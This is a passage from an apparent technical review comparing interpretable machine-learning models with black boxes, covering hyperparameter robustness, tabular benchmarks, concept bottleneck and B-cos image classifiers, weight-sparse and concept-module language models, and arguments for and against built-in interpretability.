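Model size can't fully explain the differences in accuracy either. The linear model of prices and trades has 80 slope coefficients, far fewer than the network's 8,930 parameters, yet it forecast worse on average. Laguerre also cites Shen and Xiu (2025), who found that when signals are weak and spread over many features, ridge regression can extract them but LASSO can't. Ridge keeps every feature and shrinks its coefficient, while LASSO drops most features, which makes the model more readable. A restriction has to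 suit the signal, and in the price–trade study the researchers learned from a black box which restriction would.

N-BEATS shows that ties don't require much noise, since many M4 series have strong trends or seasons and its formula can produce any forecast anyway. A direct test would take one large dataset with little noise, add noise in stages, and retune an interpretable network and a matching black box at each stage. If noise favours the built-in formula, the interpretable network should gain on the black box as noise increases. If the gap stays the same, or disappears once the black box has a suitable penalty, the advantage has some other cause.

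## Sensitivity to hyperparameters

Finding a suitable penalty for a black box uses computing time and validation data. An interpretable network that does well under most settings could therefore have a practical advantage, even if its best score is no higher. Liu and colleagues report such an advantage for NeuralBeta. Evidence from other models is less favourable, because some black boxes need hardly any tuning and making a network interpretable adds settings to tune.

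### Why a formula might help

A built-in formula supplies part of the function, so the model has less to learn in training. If NeuralBeta's network has learned nothing and gives every past day the same moderate weight, the regression layer still returns an ordinary regression estimate, pulled slightly towards the prior mean. A poorly chosen layer width or dropout rate can make the weights worse, but the layer will still run a regression with them. The unrestricted version has no regression layer, so after bad training it can output any number as beta.

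How much this helps depends on how much the formula supplies. IMN's weighted sum supplies very little, because the deep network still has to learn every coefficient for every case. An additive model is somewhere in between, because it has to learn the shape of each curve but can't pick up false interactions between features, whatever its settings.

### Best score, typical score and spread

A network that is less sensitive to hyperparameters isn't necessarily better, and which network looks preferable depends partly on the measure. Suppose network A has an accuracy of 0.90 under a tenth of all settings and 0.80 under the rest, while network B has an accuracy of 0.88 under every setting. Network A looks better when the two are compared by best accuracy, but B looks better when they are compared by typical accuracy or by how much accuracy varies across settings.

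The better choice depends on how many settings the user can try. If someone tries n random settings and validation reliably identifies the best one, A's expected accuracy is

0.90 − 0.10 × 0.9ⁿ,

because 0.9ⁿ is the chance that every try misses the good settings. B is better on average for up to 15 tries, and A is better from 16 onwards. A study with 100 tries per network would correctly report that B costs 0.02 in accuracy. A user with time for only five tries would find B ahead by about 0.04.

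### NeuralBeta's plots

In their one-factor test on real stocks, Liu and colleagues plotted the attention networks' validation error against three settings: the length of the price history (64, 128 or 256 days), the layer width (32, 64, 128 or 256 units) and the dropout rate (0, 0.25 or 0.5). Results were better with longer histories, medium widths and medium dropout rates.

The interpretable version's error varied less than the unrestricted version's from one hyperparameter value to the next, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the built-in regression formula. Its error was slightly higher than the unrestricted version's on the validation data but lower on the test data.

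However, each point in these plots is the best result across all values of the other settings. The point for a width of 256, for example, comes from the best of nine networks with that width. Each version has ten points, and its best combination overall appears in all three plots, so the points cover at most eight of the 36 combinations. A user who chose settings without much care would probably choose one of the at least 28 combinations that are missing.

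Plots of this kind can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a wide network overfits badly unless it has some dropout. The point for the widest layer would then come from a network with dropout, and the point for zero dropout would come from a narrower network, so the plots wouldn't show the overfitting.

The plots are still some evidence of robustness, because the unrestricted version varied more even when the other settings suited it best. But without repeated runs, some of the variation may be due to chance. Liu and colleagues also kept the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, at 0.0001 throughout, so the plots don't show how sensitive either version is to the learning rate.

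Chance may also help explain why the two versions swapped ranks between validation and test. If 36 networks are equally good and chance affects each score independently, the best validation score will be about two standard deviations too favourable on average. This error grows with the amount of chance variation, so performance should fall more on new data for a network whose scores vary more. The test years were also unusually turbulent, which may have mattered more.

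Plots for the three-factor test would have been more useful, because the unrestricted attention network did worse than least squares on that test even after tuning. If a few of its 36 hyperparameter combinations did well but were not identified using the validation data, its problem was sensitivity to hyperparameters. If none did well, the network had more basic trouble learning the task.

### Default and tuned models on TabArena

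TabArena offers wider evidence. Erickson and colleagues rate most models both with default settings and after tuning. The table shows Elo ratings from the October 2026 results that Cheng and colleagues reproduce. The last column shows how many percentage points tuning took off each model's average gap to the best method on each dataset.

| Model | Readable? | Default | Tuned | Gain | Reduction in gap |
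|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | No | 1,361 | 1,389 | 28 | 0.6 |
| EBM | Yes | 1,191 | 1,220 | 29 | 0.9 |
| Linear model | Yes | 861 | 949 | 88 | 3.6 |
| Random forest | No | 1,000 | 1,138 | 138 | 4.6 |
| LightGBM | No | 1,184 | 1,368 | 184 | 3.5 |
| RealMLP | No | 1,220 | 1,406 | 186 | 4.2 |

Interpretable models don't always need less tuning than black boxes. EBM gained less from tuning than LightGBM and RealMLP, but CatBoost, which is also a black box, gained no more than EBM. Linear models are easy to interpret, yet tuning reduced their gap to the best method slightly more than it reduced LightGBM's.

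The gains from tuning EBM and CatBoost are also smaller than most of the error bars on their ratings, which extend 30 to 51 points. But the default and tuned versions ran on the same datasets, so the separate error bars probably overstate the uncertainty in the difference between them.

A small gain doesn't prove that settings hardly matter, either. The developers may have chosen a very good default, and a user who changed it at random might do much worse. Most of these configurations are also averages of eight models from cross-validation, which probably reduces the effect of a bad setting.

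Tuning also changes how much the additive restriction appears to reduce performance. With default settings, EBM and LightGBM have almost the same overall rating, so each should beat the other on about half of the datasets. With these defaults, EBM was about 190 points behind LightGBM on the regression datasets but ahead of it on the classification datasets. After tuning, LightGBM is 147 points ahead overall and should win on 70 per cent of the datasets.

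The strongest options without tuning are now black boxes. The ten highest-rated entries are all tabular foundation models with default settings.

### IMN with default settings

Kadra and colleagues test IMN and TabResNet, two neural networks from the same family, with both default and tuned settings. They conclude that their findings hold without tuning, since IMN still ranks above the simple interpretable models and its average rank doesn't differ significantly from TabResNet's.

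Their scores for individual datasets, each averaged over ten random seeds, are slightly less favourable to IMN. TabResNet had the higher AUROC on 20 of the 36 datasets in the table and IMN on eight, and they tied to three decimal places on the other eight. If the two were equally good, a split at least as lopsided as 20 to eight would occur only about 4 per cent of the time. Default IMN therefore probably performs slightly worse than default TabResNet, but the average difference was 0.0025, which few users would notice.

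The difference was larger than average on some datasets. IMN trailed by 0.030 on the guillermo dataset, which has more than 4,000 features, and by 0.021 on robert, which has more than 7,000. Because robert has ten classes, IMN needs about 72,000 coefficients for each prediction there. But IMN led by 0.038 on a customer dataset in which fewer than 2 per cent of cases belong to the rarer class.

Kadra and colleagues also plotted the validation scores of every configuration they tried for IMN and CatBoost. They found the two models about equally sensitive, and IMN's scores varied little on most datasets. These plots are more informative than NeuralBeta's, which include only the best results.

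These results have two weaknesses as evidence about the formula. CatBoost belongs to a different model family, so the comparison can't show whether IMN is more or less sensitive than TabResNet. The configurations also came from a search algorithm that favours settings similar to those that have already worked well, so a user choosing at random would probably see more variation.

### Settings that interpretability adds

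IMN adds a hyperparameter for the strength of the penalty on its coefficients, and networks trained with a reward for stable coefficients add one for the weight of that reward. A search with a fixed number of trials must cover these as well as the usual hyperparameters.

TICL³ fits a linear rule to training cases similar to each new one. The user must choose the number of these neighbours, how quickly a neighbour's weight falls as similarity decreases, and the strength and type of the penalty on the coefficients. Eisenberg and colleagues used the same values of these hyperparameters for every dataset in their main results, including 400 neighbours.

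The number of neighbours affects accuracy and explanation quality in opposite ways. On the ten datasets where 30 neighbours gave higher accuracy than 400, using 400 gave better explanations according to a deletion test. Eisenberg and colleagues replaced a case's features one at a time with their training averages, starting with the feature that most supported the predicted class, and calculated the rank correlation between the number of features replaced and the total fall in that class's probability. A correlation of 1 means that the probability fell at every step, as it should if the explanation ranks the features well.

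The correlation was 0.130 higher with 400 neighbours than with 30 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.027 to 0.234). This is probably because 30 cases are too few to estimate many slopes reliably, even though a rule based on such close neighbours predicts well.

The user therefore has to decide how much accuracy to give up for better explanations. A user who cared only about accuracy would choose 30 neighbours. Dropping the local rules would give the best deletion score, because the shared linear model scored 0.610 by itself and the full model 0.530, but the shared model is far less accurate.

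A sparsity penalty can leave a model's explanations empty while barely changing its accuracy, so someone who tunes by accuracy alone might not notice. Eisenberg and colleagues also tested a faster variant of TICL³ that prepares its linear rules in advance and has an L1 penalty ten times as strong. Its accuracy on the CC-18 collection was 0.8555, against 0.8557 for the main version. Yet for 43.8 per cent of real cases and 73.3 per cent of artificial ones, every coefficient for the predicted class was zero, so the explanation gave no feature any weight. The variant also lacks the shared linear model, so the heavier penalty may not be the only cause.

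### How to measure robustness

A better test of robustness would draw settings at random from ranges fixed in advance, using the same draws for both networks wherever they share a setting. The ranges need a justification, because almost any network looks fragile if the dropout rate can go as high as 0.95. Settings that only the interpretable network has should vary too, since its users have to choose them.

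Each configuration also needs several training runs with different random seeds. If researchers average S runs per configuration, the variance they observe between configurations is roughly

variance due to settings + (variance due to seeds) / S.

Suppose single-run scores have a standard deviation of 0.012 across configurations, and changing only the seed produces a standard deviation of 0.010. The hyperparameters then account for a standard deviation of only √(0.012² − 0.010²) ≈ 0.007. With one run per configuration, a researcher could not separate the effect of the hyperparameters from that of the seed.

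Both networks should have the same budget, and the results should cover a range of budgets, because the better network at five tries may not be the better one at 100. Researchers can calculate this without further training. If v₁ to v_N are the scores of N random configurations, from worst to best, the expected best score from n random tries is

Σ vᵢ·[(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ].

For network A in the earlier example, this gives the same 0.90 − 0.10 × 0.9ⁿ. Plotting the result for each n would show where one network overtakes the other.

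Finally, a study should publish the score of every configuration, along with a measure of explanation quality for the interpretable network. For NeuralBeta, running five seeds for each of the 36 combinations and both versions would take 360 training runs per test. Liu and colleagues had already run all 36 combinations to choose the best, so they could have reported single-seed scores without extra training. Erickson and colleagues save the predictions of every model they train, so other researchers could calculate the full distribution of scores for EBM and the black boxes on TabArena. That would show whether EBM gains little from tuning because its default settings are good or because changing them has little effect.

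## Image classifiers and language models

The best recent interpretable image classifiers come within about two percentage points of a black box with the same backbone, and some match it, so the finding from tabular data largely holds for images. There is less evidence on language models. One design matches an ordinary network only with 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. Another design needs less computation and seems to lose little performance, but its developer has compared it with matching black boxes only in small training runs.

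### Why the readable units have to be learned or labelled

Rudin pointed out that a single pixel, unlike a column in a table, means very little. The same is true of many of the tokens (words or fragments of words) that language models read, so a weighted sum of pixels or tokens explains little. Ji and colleagues treat a table's raw columns as the units of explanation, but for images the units are usually a small set of feature maps that earlier layers extract.

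This can add work or reduce accuracy. If the network learns its own units, an opaque network computes them and somebody still has to work out what they mean. If people choose the units in advance, the prediction can't use any information their list leaves out. A bird classifier that predicts from only wing colour and beak shape can't separate two species that differ only in tail length, however many photographs it trains on. Somebody also has to label the training data with the chosen units.

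### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts from the image, then predicts the class from those concepts alone, usually by a weighted sum. The original 2020 version was trained on images that people had labelled with both concepts and classes. Many newer versions use a language model to list attributes for each class name, then a vision–language model, trained to match pictures with text, to score how well each attribute fits each image.

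The natural black box to compare with a concept bottleneck model is a linear probe, a single linear layer trained directly on the output of the same image encoder. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) report that bottlenecks are systematically less accurate than such probes. They also show that a bottleneck can close the gap without meaningfully using its concepts.

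The problem arises when both steps are linear. If f(x) is the encoder's output, W_c turns it into concept scores and W_f turns those into class scores, then the prediction is

W_f·W_c·f(x) = W·f(x),

which is just another linear probe. Suppose that the encoder outputs two numbers, f₁ and f₂, and the best probe computes 3f₁ + f₂. A bottleneck with the concepts c₁ = f₁ + f₂ and c₂ = f₁ − f₂ can reproduce it exactly as 2c₁ + c₂, whatever names the concepts have. With enough independent concepts, the same is true of any linear probe.

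Tapli and colleagues confirmed this on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Linear bottlenecks scored above 85 per cent whether the "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. A linear bottleneck that matches its black box is therefore no evidence that a model can predict through meaningful concepts without losing accuracy.

Tapli and colleagues put a ReLU between two linear layers in the part that predicts the concepts, so that the two steps are no longer equivalent to a single linear step. They also trained the final layer to imitate the linear probe's outputs, which narrowed the accuracy gap. They rejected a common alternative, adding unlabelled neurons beside the concepts. Those neurons raise accuracy by carrying information around the bottleneck, so part of the prediction no longer depends on anything readable.

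In results from October 2026, interpretable image classifiers nearly matched black boxes. *AnyBottle* (2026) learns from a black-box teacher, using a small set of concepts selected for each task without manual concept labels. It reached the teacher's accuracy on most of six image datasets, came within two points on dog breeds and skin lesions, and beat the teacher on flowers. The teacher was weak on skin lesions, so that dataset was a less demanding test for every method.

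Accuracy depends on the number of concepts as well as their quality. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), which builds the bottleneck from an already trained encoder, average accuracy on three datasets rose with the number of concepts and almost levelled off at 300, though 50 gave reasonable accuracy. KernelICL likewise lost accuracy on tabular data when its explanations had to be short.

### B-cos networks

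B-cos networks keep the pixels as inputs and change the layers instead. An ordinary unit computes the weighted sum w·x. A B-cos unit scales w to length 1 and multiplies the sum by a power of the cosine of the angle between w and x:

output = (w·x)·|cos(x, w)|^(B−1).

For w = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), the weighted sum is 3 and the cosine is 0.6. With B = 2, the output is their product, 1.8, which a linear unit with weights (0.6, 0) would also give for this input. Each layer therefore multiplies its input by a matrix of weights that depends on that input. Multiplying these matrices together gives a single matrix W(x) for the whole network, whose output is W(x)·x. Ji and colleagues therefore group B-cos networks with the self-explaining networks of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola.

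An ordinary ReLU network is also linear around each input, but its coefficients usually look like noise when plotted as an image. A B-cos unit can produce a large output only if its weights point in nearly the same direction as its input. Training therefore pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in the images, and the whole network's coefficients tend to resemble the object in the image. People have to view these coefficients as a picture because a standard input of 224 by 224 pixels with six colour channels has 301,056 of them for each class.

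*B-cos Networks* (2022) compares several well-known image classifiers with B-cos versions of themselves on ImageNet. The B-cos version of VGG-11 was more accurate than the original. The others lost a little accuracy (1.1 percentage points in one case), even though the conversion removed ReLU, batch normalisation and max pooling, which are standard components of these networks.

*B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) extends the method to larger networks. A B-cos ResNet-152 classified 77.0 per cent of ImageNet's validation images correctly after the standard 90 passes through the training data, and 80.2 per cent after 600 passes with extra augmentation. This 3.2-point gain is larger than the 1.1-point loss in the earlier comparison, so a study that gave only one of two networks the longer training and extra augmentation could easily reverse the result.

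*B-cosification* (2024) converts pretrained networks, including a version of the vision–language model CLIP, into interpretable ones and then fine-tunes them. This takes less computing than training an interpretable network from scratch, because the converted network reuses the original's pretraining.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Text is harder because a language model has to do many different things with the same words. Most current language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and small MLPs. The attention layers move information between positions in a text, and the MLPs process each position separately. In an ordinary transformer, nearly all the weights are non-zero, so each neuron interacts with thousands of others.

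Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code with most weights held at zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so a neuron with 2,000 possible input channels would use about two.

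They tested the models on 20 small tasks, such as deciding whether a string that opened with a single quotation mark should close with a single or a double one. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could perform it while every other part was fixed at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall prediction loss.

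The circuit for closing strings has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention layer finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

A second circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full model did fail on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

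When Gao and colleagues kept the total number of weights fixed and allowed fewer of them to be non-zero, the circuits became smaller but the model predicted code less well. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant made the circuits smaller and the predictions better, because the same number of connections could be placed in more positions. A larger model can therefore offer a better compromise between interpretability and capability, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

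The 16-fold comparison matches the models on loss, so by design it shows no gap in performance. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Part of this inefficiency comes from correctable problems, such as neurons that stop working during training. Still, Gao and colleagues expect that networks with scattered zeros will probably never approach the efficiency of dense ones, and they consider it infeasible to train frontier models this way.

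Reading the circuits also takes work after training. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each of three circuits they had chosen for looking simple. The nesting circuit left out parts with another 1,217 connections to the rest of the network.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a follow-up from July 2026, examines single weights instead of circuits. It covers a sparse model of code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and an ordinary pretrained model with 70 million parameters. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the dense models. This supports the claim that sparsity makes a network more readable, but sparsity doesn't reduce the compute it needs.

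### A concept module inside a language model

The company Guide Labs has applied the concept bottleneck to general language models. Earlier concept sets for text covered narrow tasks, such as sorting news into world, sport, business and technology. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters and 33,732 labelled concepts, ranging from broad themes to details of style.

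An ordinary language model summarises the text at each position as a list of numbers, h, and computes a score for every possible token as a weighted sum of h. Steerling-8B first rewrites h as

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε.

Here k̂ is a weighted sum of directions for the labelled concepts, û is the same kind of sum for 101,196 further concepts that the model discovers, and ε is the remainder. Because the last step is linear, each token's score is exactly the sum of contributions from individual concepts and the remainder. In the finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 discovered concepts contribute at any position.

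The remainder is defined as ε = h − k̂ − û, so h̄ always equals h. Like IMN's intercept, ε alone can determine the prediction, so the formula doesn't restrict what the model can predict. Any loss of capability has to come from training, which uses extra loss terms and dropout on ε to encourage the model to base its predictions on the concepts.

The module really restricts the model only when ε is removed. Using a backbone of 1.5 billion parameters, Madsen and colleagues found that accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, levelled off at about 0.31 without ε and 0.36 with it. Guessing scores 0.25, so the strict version lost nearly half of the model's advantage over chance, which is why they kept ε.

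Other results from the company make this penalty look smaller. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, give equations for an earlier design with no ε, and report that its learning curves almost overlapped with those of ordinary models at three sizes. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that deleting ε from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is a different test from training without ε, but the difference doesn't explain the earlier design's overlapping curves. It is therefore still uncertain how much a strict bottleneck reduces a language model's performance.

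Guide Labs' main measure of how much the model relies on concepts is the concept module's share of the total size of the contributions to each token's score, which is 87.6 per cent. This figure counts both discovered and labelled concepts, so it is an upper limit on the share that comes from concepts named in advance. Guide Labs reports that the model detects labelled concepts in unseen text with an AUC of 96.2 per cent.

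### The largest matched comparison

To measure how much the concept module reduces capability, Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of model with and without it: models that predict the next token, and diffusion language models like Steerling-8B, which learn to fill in hidden tokens. The two models in each comparison had the same backbone design, data and optimiser, and the computing budgets included the module's own calculations.

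The backbones had between 10 million and 5 billion parameters, but the interpretable models and their black-box counterparts share training budgets only from about 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. The top of that range is the largest scale at which anyone has compared an interpretable language model of this type with its black-box counterpart. With that budget, a network with 5 billion parameters could train on fewer than 3 billion tokens. Steerling-8B, the finished model, trained on 1,350 billion tokens and used roughly 700 times as much computation.

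Madsen and colleagues fitted a curve of the form loss = a·C^α to each family, where C is the computing budget. A more negative α means the loss falls faster as C grows.

| Model | α without concepts | α with concepts | Fall in loss per tenfold compute, without | Fall in loss per tenfold compute, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | −0.070 | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 | 11.5% | 15.3% |

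The models with concepts started behind, but their fitted slopes show faster improvement, so the gap shrank over the range tested. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the general argument from scale. Guide Labs' summary for the public, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), instead describes the slopes as the same and the gap as small and constant.

But the faster improvement probably reflects a handicap in the smallest models. Every model had the same concept library, which made up about 89 per cent of the parameters in the smallest models and about 5 per cent in the largest. Madsen and colleagues think this raised the small models' loss and made the slope too steep. In support of this, extending the straight-line fit to Steerling-8B's budget predicts a loss of 2.25, but the model's actual loss was 2.72.

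A more flexible curve predicted 2.61, much closer to the actual value. Guide Labs presents this as evidence that developers can plan interpretable models as reliably as opaque ones. But the forecast used only smaller models with concepts, so its accuracy doesn't show what an 8-billion-parameter model without concepts would have scored.

### Steerling-8B and other developers' models

Guide Labs compared the full-size Steerling-8B only with models from other developers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a general knowledge test (MMLU), on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and averaged over seven benchmarks. The second column gives each model's training computation as a multiple of Steerling-8B's.

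| Model | Computation | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |

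Steerling-8B's average is 6.2 points, or about 11 per cent, below the mean of the other six models. Guide Labs also states that Steerling-8B beats the models trained on comparable budgets. It does beat LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, but LLaDA, which is also a diffusion model and had a similar budget, scored 10.2 points higher. After both diffusion models were trained to follow instructions, LLaDA led by about 21 points on a different set of six benchmarks (54.7 against 33.6).

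LLaDA is the closest black-box comparison to Steerling-8B at this size, but its lead can't be attributed to the concept module. Almost all of the lead comes from general knowledge and mathematics. The two models are level on HellaSwag, and Steerling-8B is ahead on two other tests of reasoning. Madsen and colleagues trace much of Steerling-8B's weakness to training mistakes unrelated to concepts. The first training run contained little mathematics or code, and its later stages hid so many tokens that the model began to lose knowledge it had already learned. A second, shorter run with better data and fewer hidden tokens raised the mathematics score from 14.0 to 44.4 and MMLU by about 17 points, with the concept module still in place.

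All the models in the table are also small and fairly old, so even matching the best of them would not show that a frontier model could include a concept module without performing worse.

### Parameters, computation and labels

The module adds relatively few parameters to a large model because, with a fixed library, it grows in proportion to the network's width, while the backbone grows faster. It makes up about 4 per cent of Steerling-8B, and Madsen and colleagues calculate that it would fall below 1 per cent at frontier scale. The extra training computation also shrinks as a share of the total, whereas weight sparsity increases training computation a hundredfold or more.

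The module also adds settings to tune and, as with TICL³, a choice that leaves accuracy unchanged can still make the explanations worse. Madsen and colleagues often replace the model's predicted concepts with the correct labels early in training, and less often later. Removing these replacements from the first stage left capability unchanged but cut the match between concepts and their names from about 3.7 to 2.6 on a five-point scale.

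Tables need little labelling because their columns already have names, but no suitable concept library existed for general text, so Guide Labs built one with a system called Atlas. A language model attached about 500 million short tags to 44 million passages. To produce the final library, software grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones and merged near-duplicates. A smaller network then labelled about 11 billion passages containing 1.5 trillion tokens.

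People could never have labelled so much text, but a network can do it with fairly little computation. The labelling network has 0.6 billion parameters and performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads, so the full pass needed about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, or 2 to 3 per cent of the computation used to train Steerling-8B. Building the library took more computation, but developers can reuse the labels for later models.

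Automatic labels are only useful if people recognise the concepts behind them. Madsen and colleagues showed nine people lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept, drawn from a sample of 100 concepts, without naming the concept. Participants recognised a concept in 55 per cent of responses and found the words incoherent in 17 per cent. In a second test, on 34 concepts, participants rated how well each name fitted the words, without knowing where the name came from. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, against 3.50 for names written by other participants.

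## Whether built-in interpretability is worth having

A loss of about a percentage point is worth accepting only if the readable formula gives people something they couldn't get by explaining a black box afterwards or testing it well. The case is strongest for additive models, because a person can see the whole prediction rule. It is weaker for locally linear networks, because their coefficients can be zero for a feature that affects the prediction, and post hoc methods beat them on several explanation benchmarks. There is little evidence that people make better decisions when they can see a model's formula.

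### Why a post hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong

Rudin's main argument against post hoc explanation is that if a simple model always gave the same output as the black box, it could make the predictions itself and nobody would need the black box. So if the black box is necessary, the output of any simpler explanation must sometimes differ from it. An explanation that matches the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the user generally can't tell which one.

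Even if an explanation's outputs match the model's perfectly, the two may use different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores from COMPAS, the reoffending tool, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may use only age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in her data. A model that copies its scores could therefore attribute to race the effects of age and criminal history.

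The argument proves that errors exist, but not that they are common. It also applies only to explanations meant to stand in for the model. A SHAP value only divides one prediction among the features, and it can be correct without reproducing the model anywhere else. Rudin would accept many such outputs under a more modest name, such as "summaries of predictions".

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) concedes that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model's reasoning. It argues that these approximations can still improve doctors' functional understanding of a system, make teams of doctors and AI more accurate, and help doctors justify their decisions. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) warns that false but persuasive explanations create unsupported confidence, and it treats faithfulness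 as the central problem for both built-in and post-hoc explanations.

### Finding mistakes and contesting decisions

The best-known example of a readable model exposing a mistake comes from Caruana and his colleagues, who described a pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death than other patients. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and more of them survived. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have given those patients low priority. Testing on data from the same hospitals can't reveal this problem, since those data contain the same pattern.

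In an additive model, a doctor can see the asthma term and remove it. That is harder in IMN, where asthma has a different coefficient for each patient. Setting those coefficients to zero wouldn't remove asthma's influence, because the hypernetwork would still use asthma to compute the other coefficients.

Readable rules also help people combine a prediction with facts the model lacks. COMPAS doesn't take into account the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to do that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know it is left out. She also notes that people sometimes mistype COMPAS inputs. If they get 1 per cent of entries wrong, about 73 per cent of 130-item forms will contain an error, compared with 3 per cent of forms with the three items that the CORELS rule list needs. This advantage comes from having few inputs, so a black box with three inputs would share it.

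People affected by a decision may want to challenge it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argues that a useful explanation must then give clear reasons that could turn out to be false, and a way to change the decision if they do. A scorecard meets this standard well. An applicant who lost points for a late payment that never happened can have the record corrected and work out the new score. IMN's coefficients meet it less well, since correcting the record could change all of them. A disadvantage of openness is that applicants can learn to game a known rule. Lipton mentions people who improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount.

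Built-in explanations are also fast to compute. In Kadra and colleagues' test on a census dataset, IMN took 0.02 seconds to produce predictions with explanations, while running SHAP on TabResNet, the black box with the same backbone, took 565 seconds. The difference matters much more to a lender that must explain every decision than to a researcher who wants to examine 20 cases.

### Transparent models that nobody can follow

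Lipton questions whether models called "transparent" really are. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Linear models with thousands of features, very deep decision trees and unwieldy lists of rules all fail this test, and they may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

A weaker standard requires only that each part of the model have an intuitive meaning. Linear models can fail this too, because they often need heavily engineered features to compete with neural networks. Even a coefficient on an ordinary feature can be misleading. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

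Several of the networks that come closest to black-box accuracy fail the strict test badly. IMN needs about 72,000 coefficients per prediction on its widest dataset, and a full explanation from XNNTab on the forest data could involve about 250 conditions.

Rudin agrees that size matters. She notes that people can handle only about seven items at once, so she favours sparse models for tabular data. This answers Lipton, but it also means that the relevant accuracy figures are those for explanations short enough to read. KernelICL lost almost no accuracy when its explanations spread over many past cases, but it lost 1.6 percentage points when they used only five.

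Readability also depends on whether the reader understands the features. Rossberg and colleagues give the example of a rejected loan applicant who learns that their "character" score was too low, which helps only if they know what "character" measures. The researchers asked volunteers to rate how well they understood each feature in two datasets, one about customers leaving a telephone company and the other about physical signs of smoking. For each dataset, the researchers picked the ten most predictive features and kept the five that the volunteers understood best. They report that classification performance stayed high. They haven't yet tested the resulting explanations on users, and they didn't choose the volunteers from the people who would need such explanations.

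### Testing a model instead of reading it

Some critics think the demand for interpretability is a mistake. Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that the word has no precise meaning for algorithms and that interpretability is usually a means to some other end, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. People can often pursue those ends directly. A bank worried about discrimination can compare its model's error rates across groups without examining the model's coefficients.

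A similar argument is common in medical ethics. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Treatments based on plausible explanations, on the other hand, have sometimes done great harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that they were wrong. On this view, hospitals should choose the model that performs best in careful trials and use it only for the task on which they tested it. They should not choose a less accurate model because it is easier to understand, since that puts patients at risk for an uncertain benefit.

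*Trust in AI* (2022) extends the point to trust in general. Heart patients check their pulse by hand after receiving a pacemaker and gradually stop as they learn that it works. People who bet on chess rely on a player's past results, even if they can't follow the player's reasoning.

These critics reply that the pneumonia model correctly predicted who would die under normal care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to predict who would die without treatment. A hospital that defined the model's purpose carefully could have seen this without reading the formula. That is true, but people don't always notice that they are asking the wrong question, and an asthma term with the wrong sign is a strong hint. A trial in which the model decided who got urgent care would also expose the problem, but only after some patients had gone without that care.

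Defenders of interpretability add that an accurate model doesn't help patients if doctors ignore or misread its output. Experts in particular tend to reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make even small mistakes, especially when they find it opaque. But a trial that measures patients' health, rather than the model's accuracy alone, would also reflect how doctors use the output. Lipton also warns against sacrificing predictive power just to accommodate an institution's bias against new methods.

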